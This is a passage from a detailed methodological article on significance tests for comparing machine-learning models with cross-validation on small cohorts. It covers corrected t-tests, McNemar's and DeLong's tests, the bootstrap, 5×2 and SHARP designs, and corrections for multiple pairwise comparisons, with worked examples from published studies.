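Simulating only the fold differences gives an approximate answer with less computation. For the cohort of 80, the calculation below uses the corrected t-test at the 0.05 level and assumes one five-fold run, 20% discordant participants and normally distributed fold differences.

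| True correlation between folds | Power, 5 points | Power, 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 14% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 22% |

The simpler formula for fixed models gave 17% and 54%. The corrected test loses power because it allows for dependence and estimates the variance from only five values. A full simulation could give a different answer, since accuracies on such small folds change in large steps and do not exactly follow a normal distribution.

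Ghasemzadeh, Hillman and Mehta (2023) simulated nested cross-validation in *Toward Generalizable Machine Learning Models in Speech, Language, and Hearing Sciences*. They generated equal numbers of patients and healthy controls with up to 40 measurements each, only a few of which differed between the groups. For each simulated study, they selected measurements in the inner folds, trained a logistic regression and recorded its accuracy in the outer folds. They repeated this thousands of times with useful measurements and with pure noise. They counted a result as significant if its accuracy was higher than in 95% of the noise-only studies.

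This approach takes the threshold from the simulated studies, so it needs no formula for the correlation between folds. In these simulations, when two of 20 measurements differed between the groups by 0.6 standard deviations, nested ten-fold cross-validation needed about 100 patients and 100 controls for 80% power, while setting aside a single test group and tuning on the rest needed at least 200 of each.

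However, Ghasemzadeh and colleagues tested whether a model was better than chance, which is usually a much larger difference than that between two models. Their sample-size equations give 80% power with 40 patients and 40 controls if two of 20 measurements each differ between the groups by about 0.9 standard deviations. The best possible classifier would be right about 74% of the time, 24 points above chance. The equations are also reliable only within the range they were fitted to. Their average error was 3.5% for models with two to four useful measurements but 24% for models with five or six.

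A power calculation made after a study cannot replace one made beforehand. *Multimodal deep learning model integrating electronic medical records and CT images* (2026), a study of gallbladder cancer, based its power analysis on the observed accuracies, 93.33% for the new model and 86.67% for the best competitor. This assumes that the observed difference is the true one, although much of it may be due to chance. Both models were tested on the same 60 cases, so the difference amounts to four cases. Even if the true difference were 6.7 percentage points, 80% power would require at least about 115 test cases. An exact paired test on the 60 cases could not have given a p-value below 0.125, regardless of how the models' errors overlapped.

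## Tests that do not treat each outer fold as one observation

Cross-validation gives each of the 80 participants one held-out prediction from each model, but a test on five outer folds reduces these 80 paired results to five differences. Some tests use the individual predictions instead. Others divide the cohort differently so that they can estimate from the results how strongly those results depend on each other.

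### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is the large-sample version of the exact test from earlier sections, which treats discordant participants as coin flips. When Model A alone is right about $b$ participants and Model B alone about $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level. For Models A and B, $b$ is 10 and $c$ is 6, so the statistic is 0.56 and p = 0.45, the same p-value as from the exact test.

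Pooling the predictions from all five folds allows a test to reach much smaller p-values. With 16 discordant participants, the smallest attainable p-value is 0.00003, compared with 0.0625 for a Wilcoxon test on five folds. Keerthana and Hussain (2026), in *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation*, used a pooled test to compare a neural network with four simpler models on 1,000 records. Only the random forest was right on 13 records and only the network was right on about one, which gives p = 0.0018. They call the test exploratory in their results table because pooled folds violate its assumption of independence, but they report the p-value in the abstract without this warning. If dependence doubled the variance of the difference, the p-value would be about 0.03.

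The test assumes that a single trained version of each model produced all the predictions, but five-fold cross-validation uses five versions of each. If Model A's version for fold 3 is poor, its errors on those 16 people share a cause. The overlapping training sets also make the results of different folds dependent. The size of the effect depends on how much the models vary with their training data. If this variation raises the standard error of the difference from 5.0 to 5.8 points, as in the earlier example, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to about 9%. With so few discordant participants, the exact version of the test has a false-positive rate of only about 3% when its assumptions hold, so the rate can rise somewhat before it exceeds 5%.

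Dietterich described the test for a single split into training and test data, where every prediction comes from the same two models. Even then, he noted, the test does not measure variation from the choice of training data or from randomness in the algorithm, and it compares models trained on only part of the cohort. A single split also leaves few people for testing. If the researchers set aside a third of the 80 participants, about five of the 27 test cases would be discordant. The exact test needs at least six discordant cases to reach significance, so the study would usually have no chance of detecting a difference.

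### DeLong's test

DeLong's test compares two AUCs. For each participant with the disease, the researchers calculate the share of healthy participants to whom the model gave a lower score. For each healthy participant, they calculate the share of ill participants with a higher score. The average of these shares, in either group, is the AUC. They then subtract Model B's share from Model A's for every person. If these differences have variance $S_1^2$ among the 40 ill participants and $S_0^2$ among the 40 healthy ones, the test statistic is

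$$z=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_A-\mathrm{AUC}_B}{\sqrt{S_1^2/40+S_0^2/40}}$$

This formula accounts for each person belonging to 40 pairs and for the correlation between the two models' scores. It does not account for training, which helps explain the false positives that Zeng and colleagues found with this test.

Pooling causes another problem for the AUC because it compares scores from different models, such as a patient's score from the fold 1 model and a healthy person's score from the fold 3 model. If one model tends to give everyone higher scores, some pairs end up in the wrong order even though each model ranks its own test group well. Comparing people only within folds avoids this but leaves out most pairs.

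The standard error calculated earlier for AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75 was 4 to 5 points, so the observed difference would have to be about 8 to 10 points to be significant, even if the test's assumptions held.

### The paired bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing new samples from the data. In the paired version, the researchers draw 80 participants at random from the cohort of 80, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. They keep both models' results for each person together and calculate the difference in accuracy in each sample. After perhaps 10,000 samples, the middle 95% of the differences form a confidence interval, which runs from about −5 to +15 percentage points for Models A and B.

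Unlike DeLong's test, the bootstrap works for any performance measure. If each person supplies many recordings, resampling people rather than individual recordings keeps each person's recordings together. *The impact of cross-validation choices on pBCI classification metrics*, a study of brain-computer interfaces, drew 15 people with replacement 10,000 times to measure how much accuracy depended on the form of cross-validation.

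The interval for Models A and B is too narrow for a claim about learning procedures, because every draw reuses the predictions of the same trained models. Repeating the whole cross-validation on each draw of people would include the variation from training, but copies of one person could land in both the training and test folds. It is safer to train both models on the people drawn and test them on those left out. With 80 participants, about 51 different people would be in the training set and 29 in the test set.

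Zeng and colleagues tried this method with 300 draws and took the interval from the middle 95% of the differences. It controlled false positives but had low power, because the interval reflects how much the result varies from one split to another, and the average over all splits varies less. In another version, they drew 1,000 values from the fold differences and ran a naive t-test on them. This produced a very high false-positive rate, because repeating the same fold differences adds no information. Readers therefore cannot judge a result when researchers report only that they "used the bootstrap".

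The empirical test of differences, which some brain-imaging studies use, also depends on the spread of individual results. Its p-value is twice the share of fold differences that favour the model that is worse on most folds. In the cohort of 80, fold differences have a standard deviation of about 11 points, so Model A would need an average lead of about 22 points to reach significance. This test had the lowest power of all the tests that account for fold dependence.

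### Frozen models on new patients

Barmperis, Menegaki and colleagues (2026), in *Organ Segmentation with Machine Learning Models*, trained ten types of network to outline 15 abdominal organs, using five-fold cross-validation on 300 CT scans. They reported only averages and standard deviations for these scans, without significance tests. They argued that a test on the pooled predictions would treat five separate model comparisons as one, and that testing each fold separately and combining the p-values would not help because the folds' training sets overlap.

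For significance tests, they combined the five trained versions of each network into one frozen model and ran it on 100 scans from a different collection. Each scan provided one paired difference between the same two models, so the scans were independent observations and a Wilcoxon test across them was valid.

A version of nnU-Net with extra layers led the plain version by 0.4 points of Dice score on the original scans, but on the new scans the plain version led by a median of 0.05 points (p = 0.11). U-Mamba trailed the plain version by a median of 0.21 points (p = 0.04), and the other seven networks were clearly worse (p < 0.00001 for each). One of those seven, Attention U-Net, fell from third in cross-validation to seventh on the new scans.

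The results near the top of the ranking are less certain than the p-values suggest. The researchers chose the leader after seeing the new scores and then ran one-sided tests in its favour. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, raising U-Mamba's to 0.08. The reference outlines also came from an automated method derived from nnU-Net, which may have favoured the two nnU-Net models. Neither problem is likely to explain the large gaps lower in the ranking.

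Testing on new patients avoids the dependence between folds, but a small sample is still noisy. If one model is right and the other wrong for 20% of patients, a test on 100 new patients has about 20% power to detect a five-point difference in accuracy and 63% power to detect a ten-point difference. Barmperis and colleagues could detect much smaller differences because they used the Dice score, which measures how well each outline fits instead of only whether it is right or wrong. The test also compares only the trained models, and a training procedure that usually works better could have produced the worse model this time.

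### Five repeats of two-fold cross-validation

Dietterich designed the 5×2 test to include variation from training. The researchers divide the 80 participants into two halves of 40, train both models on one half and test them on the other, and then swap the halves. This gives two differences, $D_{A}$ and $D_{B}$, from training sets that share no one. They do this five times with new random halves. For each repeat $r$, the variance estimate is $S_r^2=(D_{Ar}-D_{Br})^2/2$, and the test statistic is

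$$t=\frac{D_{A1}}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{r=1}^{5}S_r^2}}$$

with five degrees of freedom. The numerator is a single difference, from the first half of the first repeat. Dietterich found that averages over correlated folds were occasionally far from the true difference, which produced false positives, and that using one difference made the statistic well behaved. The test still assumes that the two differences in a repeat are independent, as are the five variance estimates. Neither assumption is strictly true, since each half serves as training data for one difference and test data for the other, and all five repeats use the same cohort.

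The choice of numerator wastes most of the data, and it makes the result depend on which difference happened to come first. These invented results show how much this can matter:

| Repeat | First difference, points | Second difference, points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +7.5 | +2.5 |
| 2 | 0 | +10.0 |
| 3 | +5.0 | 0 |
| 4 | +12.5 | −2.5 |
| 5 | +2.5 | +7.5 |

The test gives p = 0.29. If the 12.5-point difference had come first, p would be 0.10, and if one of the zeros had, p would be 1. Alpaydin (1999), in *Combined 5 X 2 Cv F Test*, proposed a version that uses all ten differences:

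$$F=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}(D_{Ar}^2+D_{Br}^2)}{2\sum_{r=1}^{5}S_r^2}$$

Researchers compare the result to an F-distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom. For the table above, p is 0.52 whatever the order. In Alpaydin's simulations, this version had fewer false positives and more power than the original.

With 80 participants, the difference in one half has a standard deviation of about 7 points, so a difference must be at least about 18 points to be significant in the original test. If the test's assumptions held, it would have about 9% power to detect a true difference of five points and 22% to detect ten. Each model also trains on only 40 people, compared with 64 in five-fold cross-validation.

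Dietterich found the 5×2 test slightly more powerful than McNemar's test on a single train-test split. The naive t-test on ten folds had more power than either, but also more false positives. He recommended the 5×2 test for algorithms that researchers can train ten times, and McNemar's test for those they can train only once.

### SHARP, a test based on separate halves

The SHARP test (Split-HAlf RePeated), which Zeng and colleagues proposed, also divides the cohort in half, but it never trains on one half and tests on the other. For the cohort of 80, it works like this:

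1. Divide the participants at random into two halves of 40, with 20 ill people in each.
2. Run five-fold cross-validation inside the first half. Both models train on 32 people and are tested on the other eight, five times over. Average the five fold differences to get $D_A$.
3. Do the same inside the second half to get $D_B$.
4. Repeat all of this with new random halves. Zeng and colleagues used 60 repeats with five folds.

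In each SHARP repeat, the averages $D_A$ and $D_B$ are independent because they come from different people. An unusual group of patients in the first half affects $D_A$ but not $D_B$, so its effect appears in the difference between them. Ordinary cross-validation does not produce two independent averages to compare in this way.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one half's average and $\rho$ the correlation between averages from different repeats. The squared gap between $D_A$ and $D_B$, divided by two, equals $\sigma^2$ on average. The same calculation for two averages from different repeats gives $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, because whatever they share cancels out. Together, these two quantities determine $\rho$. With $J$ repeats, the variance of the overall mean is

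$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar D)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right)$$

Zeng and colleagues tried several ways of estimating the two unknowns. The one that best controlled false positives assumes that the models are equally good. Dividing the mean difference by the resulting standard error gives a z-score.

As with other forms of cross-validation, more repeats cannot make up for having few participants. Random halves from two repeats share 20 of their 40 people on average, which makes $\rho$ about 0.5 if shared test participants are the only source of correlation. If $\sigma$ is 7 points, the standard error is then 5.0 points however many repeats are run, the same as for two fixed models tested once on 80 people. More repeats do reduce the noise from training and make the estimate of the correlation more stable.

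SHARP's false positive rate was near or below 5% in almost all of the 420 simulated conditions, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. Its power was on average 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test. It was slightly more powerful than the corrected resampled t-test in one set of simulations and about equally powerful in another.

The gain of 27.8 points would not carry over to a five-point difference in the cohort of 80. Even a comparison of two fixed models has only about 17% power there, so SHARP could improve on the 5×2 test's 9% by at most eight points. The simulated samples had between 100 and 2,000 cases, and the differences between the models were often very large because Zeng and colleagues trained one model on correct labels and the other on data with 10% to 100% of the labels scrambled.

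SHARP's main drawback for a small study is that it leaves few people in each training set. It compares models trained on 32 people, while the researchers probably want to know how the models perform after training on 80, and the ranking can change between these sizes. Small test folds can also miss rare classes. Zeng and colleagues could not use samples of 100 for their handwriting data because the test folds might not have contained all ten digits. For these reasons, they recommend the corrected resampled t-test as a reasonable alternative when the sample is small.

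SHARP also takes much more computing. With 60 repeats, two halves and five folds, each model goes through 600 outer folds. With the tuning described earlier, that requires 48,600 fits per model, compared with 405 for one run of nested cross-validation.

### Different set-ups, different results

The number of folds and repeats can determine whether a comparison is significant. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical variability in comparing accuracy of neuroimaging based classification models*, showed this with pairs of classifiers designed so that neither had an advantage. In every fold, they trained a logistic regression, drew a random set of numbers, and made one classifier by adding these numbers to the model's coefficients and another by subtracting them. They then compared the two sets of scores.

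The researchers used brain scans from three public collections to recognise Alzheimer's disease in 444 people, autism in 600 and the sex of 1,000 children. They ran the whole procedure 100 times for each combination of folds and repeats. On the children's scans, increasing the number of cross-validation runs from one to ten raised the share of naive t-tests that were significant by 49 percentage points on average. Increasing the number of folds from two to 50 raised it by 7 points. The corrected t-test gave higher p-values, but its results still changed with the set-up. The results of McNemar's and DeLong's tests varied less with the number of folds.

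These shares are not pure false-positive rates, because the researchers used the same random numbers in every fold, which could give one classifier in each pair a small real advantage. They also adjusted the size of the change for each dataset to keep the p-values in a similar range. Their experiment is therefore better evidence that the set-up affects the result than it is evidence of how often each test is wrong.

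Jafrasteh and colleagues then compared all ten pairs of five ordinary classifiers on the same three datasets. They used 25 set-ups, combining 2, 5, 10, 25 or 50 folds with 1, 2, 4, 6 or 10 repeats. On average across all pairs and datasets, the difference was significant in 44% of set-ups with McNemar's test, 37% with the naive t-test, 33% with the corrected t-test and 30% with DeLong's test.

On the Alzheimer's data, a support vector machine had an average accuracy of 80% and logistic regression 78%. The difference was significant in eight of the 25 set-ups with the naive t-test, seven with McNemar's test and six with the corrected t-test. DeLong's test, which compares AUCs rather than accuracies, showed no significant difference in any set-up. A team could therefore use a common test and an ordinary form of cross-validation to report either that the support vector machine was significantly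 better or that there was no significant difference.

For comparing learning procedures by cross-validation on one dataset, the corrected t-test seems a better choice than McNemar's or DeLong's test, given the false positives that Zeng and colleagues found with DeLong's test. Jafrasteh and colleagues recommend always using McNemar's or DeLong's test in this setting because these tests depend less on the number of folds, but a test can give similar results at every number of folds and still produce too many false positives.

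### Fixing the analysis in advance

Even an honest team can take advantage of the freedom to choose the number of folds. It might try five folds, get p = 0.08, decide that ten would give the models more training data, and get p = 0.04. The reason is sensible, but the team probably would not have looked for one if the first result had been significant. Readers see only the final analysis, which looks normal. Jafrasteh and colleagues searched a database of medical papers and found studies using every number of folds from two to ten, and many using more than 20.

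If two models are equally good and a team tries ten valid analyses, the chance that at least one is significant ranges from about 5% if the analyses almost always agree to about 40% if they are almost unrelated.

The p-value can also depend on how participants are randomly divided into folds. Model A was right about four more participants than Model B. If a different division left every prediction unchanged but had Model A win four folds by one participant each and tie the fifth, the mean difference would still be five points. However, the naive p-value would fall from 0.24 to 0.016, and the corrected one from 0.41 to 0.056.

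Researchers should choose the number of folds, the number of repeats, the random seed for splitting the data, the performance measure and the test before they see any results. The plan should also state whether the test is one-sided or two-sided and exactly which numbers go into it. Zeng and colleagues already ask authors to report most of these details. A dated public plan lets readers check that the choices were made before the results were seen. If the team later tries other set-ups, it can report all of them alongside the planned analysis.

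For a cohort of 80, the most practical plan is usually to run the corrected resampled t-test on several repeats of five-fold cross-validation and, if the team can recruit new patients, to test the frozen models on them as well. The table compares the options. Its power figures assume a true difference of five points with 20% of participants discordant or, for DeLong's test, AUCs of 0.80 and 0.75. Only the figures for the corrected test allow for variation from training.

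| Test | Validity for comparing learning procedures | Power, 5 points | Fit to fewer than 100 participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive paired t-test on folds | Too many false positives, worse with repeats | Not meaningful | Poor |
| Wilcoxon test on five folds | Ignores fold dependence | 0% at the 0.05 level, two-sided | Poor |
| Corrected resampled t-test | Approximate, with a mild excess of false positives in some conditions | 9% with one run, more with repeats | Good; trains on 64 of 80 |
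| McNemar's test, pooled folds | Ignores variation from training | About 11%, exact version | Useful as a description |
| DeLong's test, pooled folds | Ignores variation from training; mixes scores from different models | About 16% to 23% | Useful as a description |
| Paired bootstrap, pooled folds | Ignores variation from training | About 17% | Useful for a rough interval |
| 5×2 t-test | Good control of false positives | About 9% | Weak; trains on 40 of 80 |
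| 5×2 F-test | Good control of false positives | Higher than the 5×2 t-test | Weak; trains on 40 of 80 |
| SHARP | Good control of false positives at 100 or more cases | At most about 17% | Limited; trains on 32 of 80 |
| Frozen models on 100 new patients | Valid for the trained models only | About 20% | Good if new patients are available |

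## Correcting for many pairwise comparisons

A team comparing six models on the cohort of 80 must run its chosen test 15 times, once for each pair. Ten models make 45 pairs. Reporting both accuracy and AUC doubles the number of tests, and predicting a second clinical outcome doubles it again, to 60 for six models and 180 for ten.

If all six models are equally good and each test has a false-positive rate of 5%, the 15 tests produce 0.75 false rejections per study on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false rejection would be 54%. If every pair of models disagrees equally often, the chance falls to about 37%, because false rejections tend to occur together. For example, a model that happens to suit these patients may beat several others at once.

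### Families of tests and two error rates

A family is the set of tests that researchers interpret together and whose errors they want to limit as a whole. If a paper will report any pair of models that differs, all 15 pairs belong to the family. If it will also report differences in AUC, the family has 30 tests. Researchers should define the family before seeing any results, because dropping uninteresting comparisons afterwards makes the remaining ones look more convincing than they are.

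The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false rejection in the family. The false discovery rate (FDR) allows some errors but limits their expected share of all rejections. With $R$ rejections, of which $V$ are false,

$$\mathrm{FDR}=\mathrm{E}\!\left[\frac{V}{\max(R,1)}\right]$$

so a study without rejections counts as zero. If all the models are equally good, every rejection is false and the two rates are the same. If some models differ, the FDR is usually lower, so a procedure that controls only the FDR can reject more.

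Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The control of the false discovery rate in multiple testing under dependency*, illustrate the difference with a trial of a drug for patients whose breast cancer had spread to the bones. The trial compared 18 endpoints and reported all six p-values below 0.05 as significant without correction. Controlling the FDR at 5% leaves four of these findings, and controlling the family-wise error rate leaves two.

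Controlling the family-wise error rate is probably better for a study that will recommend one model to a hospital, because a single false positive could determine which model the hospital chooses. Controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) suits a study that screens many models and will retest the promising ones.

Splitting a large family of tests into smaller ones and controlling the FDR in each may not control it across all the tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that separate control ensures overall control only if the families are large and do not consist entirely of true null hypotheses. Four families of 15 tests on similar models may not meet either condition.

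### Four procedures and one list of p-values

Each procedure below takes $m$ p-values, sorted from smallest, $p_{(1)}$, to largest, $p_{(m)}$, and an error rate $\alpha$, here 5%.

- Bonferroni: reject every hypothesis with a p-value of at most $\alpha/m$.
- Holm: compare $p_{(1)}$ with $\alpha/m$, $p_{(2)}$ with $\alpha/(m-1)$, and so on. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold and reject only the hypotheses before it.
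- Benjamini–Hochberg: find the largest rank $k$ for which $p_{(k)}\le k\alpha/m$, and reject the hypotheses with the $k$ smallest p-values. If there is no such rank, reject nothing.
- Benjamini–Yekutieli: do the same with $\alpha$ divided by $1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1m$, which is 3.32 for 15 tests.

Bonferroni and Holm control the family-wise error rate, and the other two control the false discovery rate (FDR). Suppose the 15 pairs give p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.009, 0.012 and 0.030, and ten above 0.05. The table gives the threshold for each of the five smallest p-values.

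| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg | Benjamini–Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 0.0010 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0067 | 0.0020 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.0033 | 0.0038 | 0.0100 | 0.0030 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0033 | 0.0042 | 0.0133 | 0.0040 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0033 | 0.0045 | 0.0167 | 0.0050 |
| Rejections | | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Without correction, the team would have reported five significant differences. Benjamini–Hochberg keeps four of them, and the other three procedures each keep one. That one narrowly passes under Benjamini–Yekutieli, where the exact threshold is 0.001005.

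*Multiple testing* (2026) describes Benjamini–Hochberg as a step-up method: it finds the largest p-value below its threshold and rejects that hypothesis and all those with smaller p-values, even if some exceed their own thresholds. If the second p-value had been 0.008 instead of 0.004, it would have exceeded its threshold of 0.0067, but the procedure would still have rejected all four hypotheses because the fourth p-value, 0.012, is below 0.0133. Software often reports an adjusted p-value for each hypothesis, which is the lowest FDR level at which the procedure would reject it. With the original p-values, the adjusted values for the four rejected pairs are 0.015, 0.030, 0.045 and 0.045.

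The result for one pair therefore depends on the rest of the family. Suppose the team adds two very poor models to its six. The family grows to 28 pairs, and the 12 comparisons between a very poor model and an original one all give tiny p-values. The p-value of 0.030 now has rank 17 and a threshold of 0.0304, so it becomes a discovery, although the two models it compares have not changed. The procedure still controls the FDR, because the 12 added rejections are correct and lower the proportion of false ones. However, a reader who cares only about the close comparisons gets less protection than the 5% suggests. Bonferroni and Holm have the opposite weakness, since every added model makes their thresholds stricter.

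### Pairwise tests share models

Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini–Yekutieli work under any dependence between the tests. The original proof for Benjamini–Hochberg requires independent tests. Benjamini and Yekutieli extended it to a form of positive dependence in which a higher test statistic for any true null hypothesis never makes high values of the other statistics less likely.

Pairwise comparisons do not satisfy this condition in general. Suppose the six scores have equal variance and every pair of scores has the same correlation. The differences A − B and A − C then have a correlation of +0.5, because a lucky result for Model A raises both. But A − B and B − C have a correlation of −0.5, because a lucky result for Model B lowers the first and raises the second. Reversing some of the differences does not help, because at least one of the three correlations among any three models' differences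 stays negative. The 15 tests form 105 pairs, 60 of which share a model.

According to *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure* (2026), positive dependence is much harder to verify for two-sided tests than for one-sided tests, where nonnegative correlations are enough if the statistics follow a normal distribution.

Benjamini and Yekutieli left open whether Benjamini–Hochberg controls the FDR for pairwise comparisons of normal means. Liu, Leung and Shao (2017), in *False discovery control for pairwise comparisons*, report that Williams, Jones and Tukey had already obtained satisfactory results in extensive simulations in 1999 and considered the procedure the best available. Liu and colleagues then proved that it controls the FDR when the number of groups and the number of observations per group are both large and at least one difference is clear. They counted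 a rejection as an error if the groups were equal or if the apparent direction of the difference was wrong.

Six models are not a large number, so the simulations are more useful here than the proof. They compared between five and 40 groups at a nominal level of 20%. No two groups were exactly equal, so the only possible error was to get the direction of a difference wrong, and the theoretical limit on the share of such errors was 10%. The share was at most about 8% when the groups differed very little, including with only five groups, and it was lower when they differed more.

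Each group in these simulations contained different observations, whereas the six models are tested on the same patients. This doesn't matter if all pairs of models are equally correlated, because whatever the scores have in common cancels when one model's score is subtracted from another's. It could matter if, say, two of the models are almost identical neural networks and the other four are unrelated to them.

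Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the FDR when two-sided tests are correlated, even if their statistics are normally distributed. Many statisticians had believed otherwise, but Dobriban (2026), in *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR*, gave a counterexample found by GPT-5.6 Pro. In it, one common factor moves the true null statistics in one direction and the real effects in the other. At a nominal level of 1%, the FDR exceeds 1.04% when the number of tests is large enough. This excess is small, but *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) showed that the worst-case ratio of the FDR to the nominal level grows as the level approaches zero, so no fixed multiple of the level is a safe limit for every such set of tests. *Uniform FDR consistency of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure under Gaussian dependence* (2026) proved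 an upper bound on the inflation, so a team can still make the FDR as low as it likes by choosing a low enough nominal level.

For a family of 15 comparisons, Benjamini and Yekutieli's result limits the FDR of Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% to at most 5% × 3.32, or 16.6%, under any dependence between the tests. The evidence for pairwise comparisons suggests that the true FDR is usually below 5%.

Even when the FDR is under control, the share of false findings in a single study can be far from the average. In *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, Sun (2026) calculated that for thousands of tests with a typical correlation of 0.1, the average share moves by only about 1% of its nominal value, but its standard deviation across studies is about 60% of that value. The 15 pairwise tests are far fewer and have a typical correlation of almost 0.4 by the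 same measure. If a study reports four differences at an FDR of 5%, all four could be false if one model scored well by chance, while in most other studies none would be. The 5% therefore does not mean that about 0.2 of these four differences are false.

In most small families of tests, Holm's procedure is a better option than Benjamini–Yekutieli for a team that wants a guarantee under any dependence. It controls the family-wise error rate and therefore the FDR too. With 15 tests, its thresholds are higher than those of Benjamini–Yekutieli for the first four ranks, so Benjamini–Yekutieli can reject more hypotheses only if at least five p-values are very small. Fithian and Lei (2020), in *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence*, developed a procedure that always rejects at least as many hypotheses as Benjamini–Yekutieli, but researchers must know at least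 part of the dependence structure to use it. For cross-validated models, they would have to estimate that structure from the same 80 people.

### No correction repairs an invalid p-value

All four procedures assume that each p-value is valid on its own. If a test ignores the dependence between folds, its p-values are too small before correction, and a stricter threshold only partly compensates.

Suppose the 15 p-values in the worked example came from naive paired t-tests on one run of five-fold cross-validation. The corrected resampled t-test divides each $t$ from such a run by 1.5, which changes the five smallest p-values to 0.005, 0.017, 0.034, 0.044 and 0.093. Benjamini–Hochberg then rejects none of the null hypotheses, so all four discoveries depended on treating the folds as independent.

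Repeated cross-validation makes these corrections less effective when they are applied to the naive t-test. With ten runs of five folds and a correlation of 0.2 between fold differences, the Bonferroni threshold for 15 tests lowers the test's false-positive rate only from 59% to about 40%, when it should be 0.33%. With 100 runs, the rate falls only from 86% to 79%. Benjamini–Hochberg offers even less protection here, because many small p-values raise the thresholds for the others.

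In *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, Marraffini, Mahuas and colleagues (2026) predicted people's cognitive scores from brain scans in two datasets, of 876 and 955 people, and compared a new way of summarising the scans with established ones. Twenty repeats of ten-fold cross-validation gave 200 fold differences for each comparison. They corrected for both problems in the right order, first using the corrected resampled t-test to account for overlapping training sets, then applying Benjamini–Hochberg within each dataset to account for multiple comparisons.

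Their paper reports naive and corrected results for ten comparisons. All ten naive p-values are below 0.05, most of them by many orders of magnitude, but only five comparisons remain significant after correction for fold dependence and multiple tests. In one of the five that lost significance, the new method improved the correlation between predicted and actual scores by 0.028, and the p-value rose from 6.6 × 10⁻¹¹ to 0.153. The correction for fold dependence makes the standard error 4.8 times as large, which by itself raises the p-value to about 0.15, and the adjustment for multiple tests adds very little.

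Marraffini and colleagues estimate that this comparison would need about 2,000 people to reach significance. They advise reading their adjusted p-values as upper bounds because the corrected test is conservative. This advice is too confident, since Zeng and colleagues found conditions in which the same test rejects the null hypothesis slightly too often, particularly with ten folds.

### Correction and the smallest attainable p-value

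A rank test on a few folds can produce only a few distinct p-values, and even the smallest may not be significant after correction. The table shows how many pairs must have the smallest possible two-sided Wilcoxon p-value before Benjamini–Hochberg at 5% rejects any null hypothesis, assuming no larger p-value meets its own threshold.

| Outer folds | Smallest attainable p-value | Pairs needed, of 15 | Pairs needed, of 45 |
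|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0625 | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 0.0313 | 10 | 29 |
| 7 | 0.0156 | 5 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.0078 | 3 | 8 |
| 9 | 0.0039 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.0020 | 1 | 2 |
| 11 | 0.0010 | 1 | 1 |

With six folds, the procedure can reject a null hypothesis only if at least ten of the 15 pairs have a model that wins every fold. If three excellent models each beat three poor ones in all six folds, but no other pair has a model that wins every fold, there are only nine such pairs and the procedure rejects nothing. If the only such pairs are the five in which one model beats each of the others, the study needs at least seven folds to detect any difference.

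Bonferroni and Holm corrections require at least 10 folds for 15 pairs of models and at least 11 for 45. Even with 10 folds, a pair passes the Bonferroni threshold for 15 pairs only if one model outperforms the other on every fold, because the next-smallest possible p-value, 0.0039, is above the threshold.

Some correction procedures account for the limited set of possible p-values. *A discrete modification of the Benjamini-Yekutieli procedure* (2016) shows that this can improve on the standard version, but the adjustment cannot make up for the low power of a study with five folds.

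A benchmark of breast-cancer models combined all these difficulties. Priyanka, Narendra and Rao (2026), in *A patient-aware benchmarking of CNN and transformer architectures*, trained nine neural networks on 7,909 microscope images from only 82 patients. They used five folds and kept each patient's images in a single fold. Average accuracies ranged from 90.7% to 92.7%. They compared all 36 pairs of models using the naive t-test and the Wilcoxon test, with a Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014.

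The Wilcoxon test needs at least 11 folds to pass this threshold. With five, its lowest possible p-value is 0.0625, which 12 of the 36 pairs have. The naive t-test for EfficientNetB0 against ResNet50 does pass, with a p-value of 0.0005, although the abstract reports that no difference was significant after correction. Priyanka and colleagues acknowledge this in their results but set it aside because the Wilcoxon test does not support it. That is a weak reason, since the Wilcoxon test could not have supported any difference with five folds. A better reason is that the folds are not independent. The corrected resampled t-test accounts for this and would raise the p-value to about 0.0024, which is above the threshold.

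The reported p-value for this pair also doesn't match the fold accuracies in the paper, which give a naive p-value of about 0.40 and a Wilcoxon p-value of 0.44 because EfficientNetB0 did better in one of the five folds. The reported tests may have used a different measure or different training runs. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the reported p-values are poor evidence about any particular pair.

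### What correction costs in power

The next table applies the Bonferroni threshold to two fixed models tested on the same 80 people, with 20% of participants discordant. The last column gives the number of participants needed for 80% power to detect a five-point difference.

| Comparisons in the family | Threshold | Power, 5 points | Power, 10 points | Participants needed, 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
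| 1 | 0.05 | 17% | 54% | 630 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 6% | 30% | 930 |
| 15 | 0.0033 | 3% | 19% | 1,140 |
| 45 | 0.0011 | 1% | 11% | 1,340 |
| 60 | 0.0008 | 1% | 10% | 1,390 |

Correcting for 15 comparisons lowers the power to detect a five-point difference from 17% to about 3%. It also makes the significant differences more exaggerated. With 16 discordant participants, the split must be at least 15 to 1 to reach significance in an exact test, so any significant difference is at least 17.5 points, three and a half times the true one.

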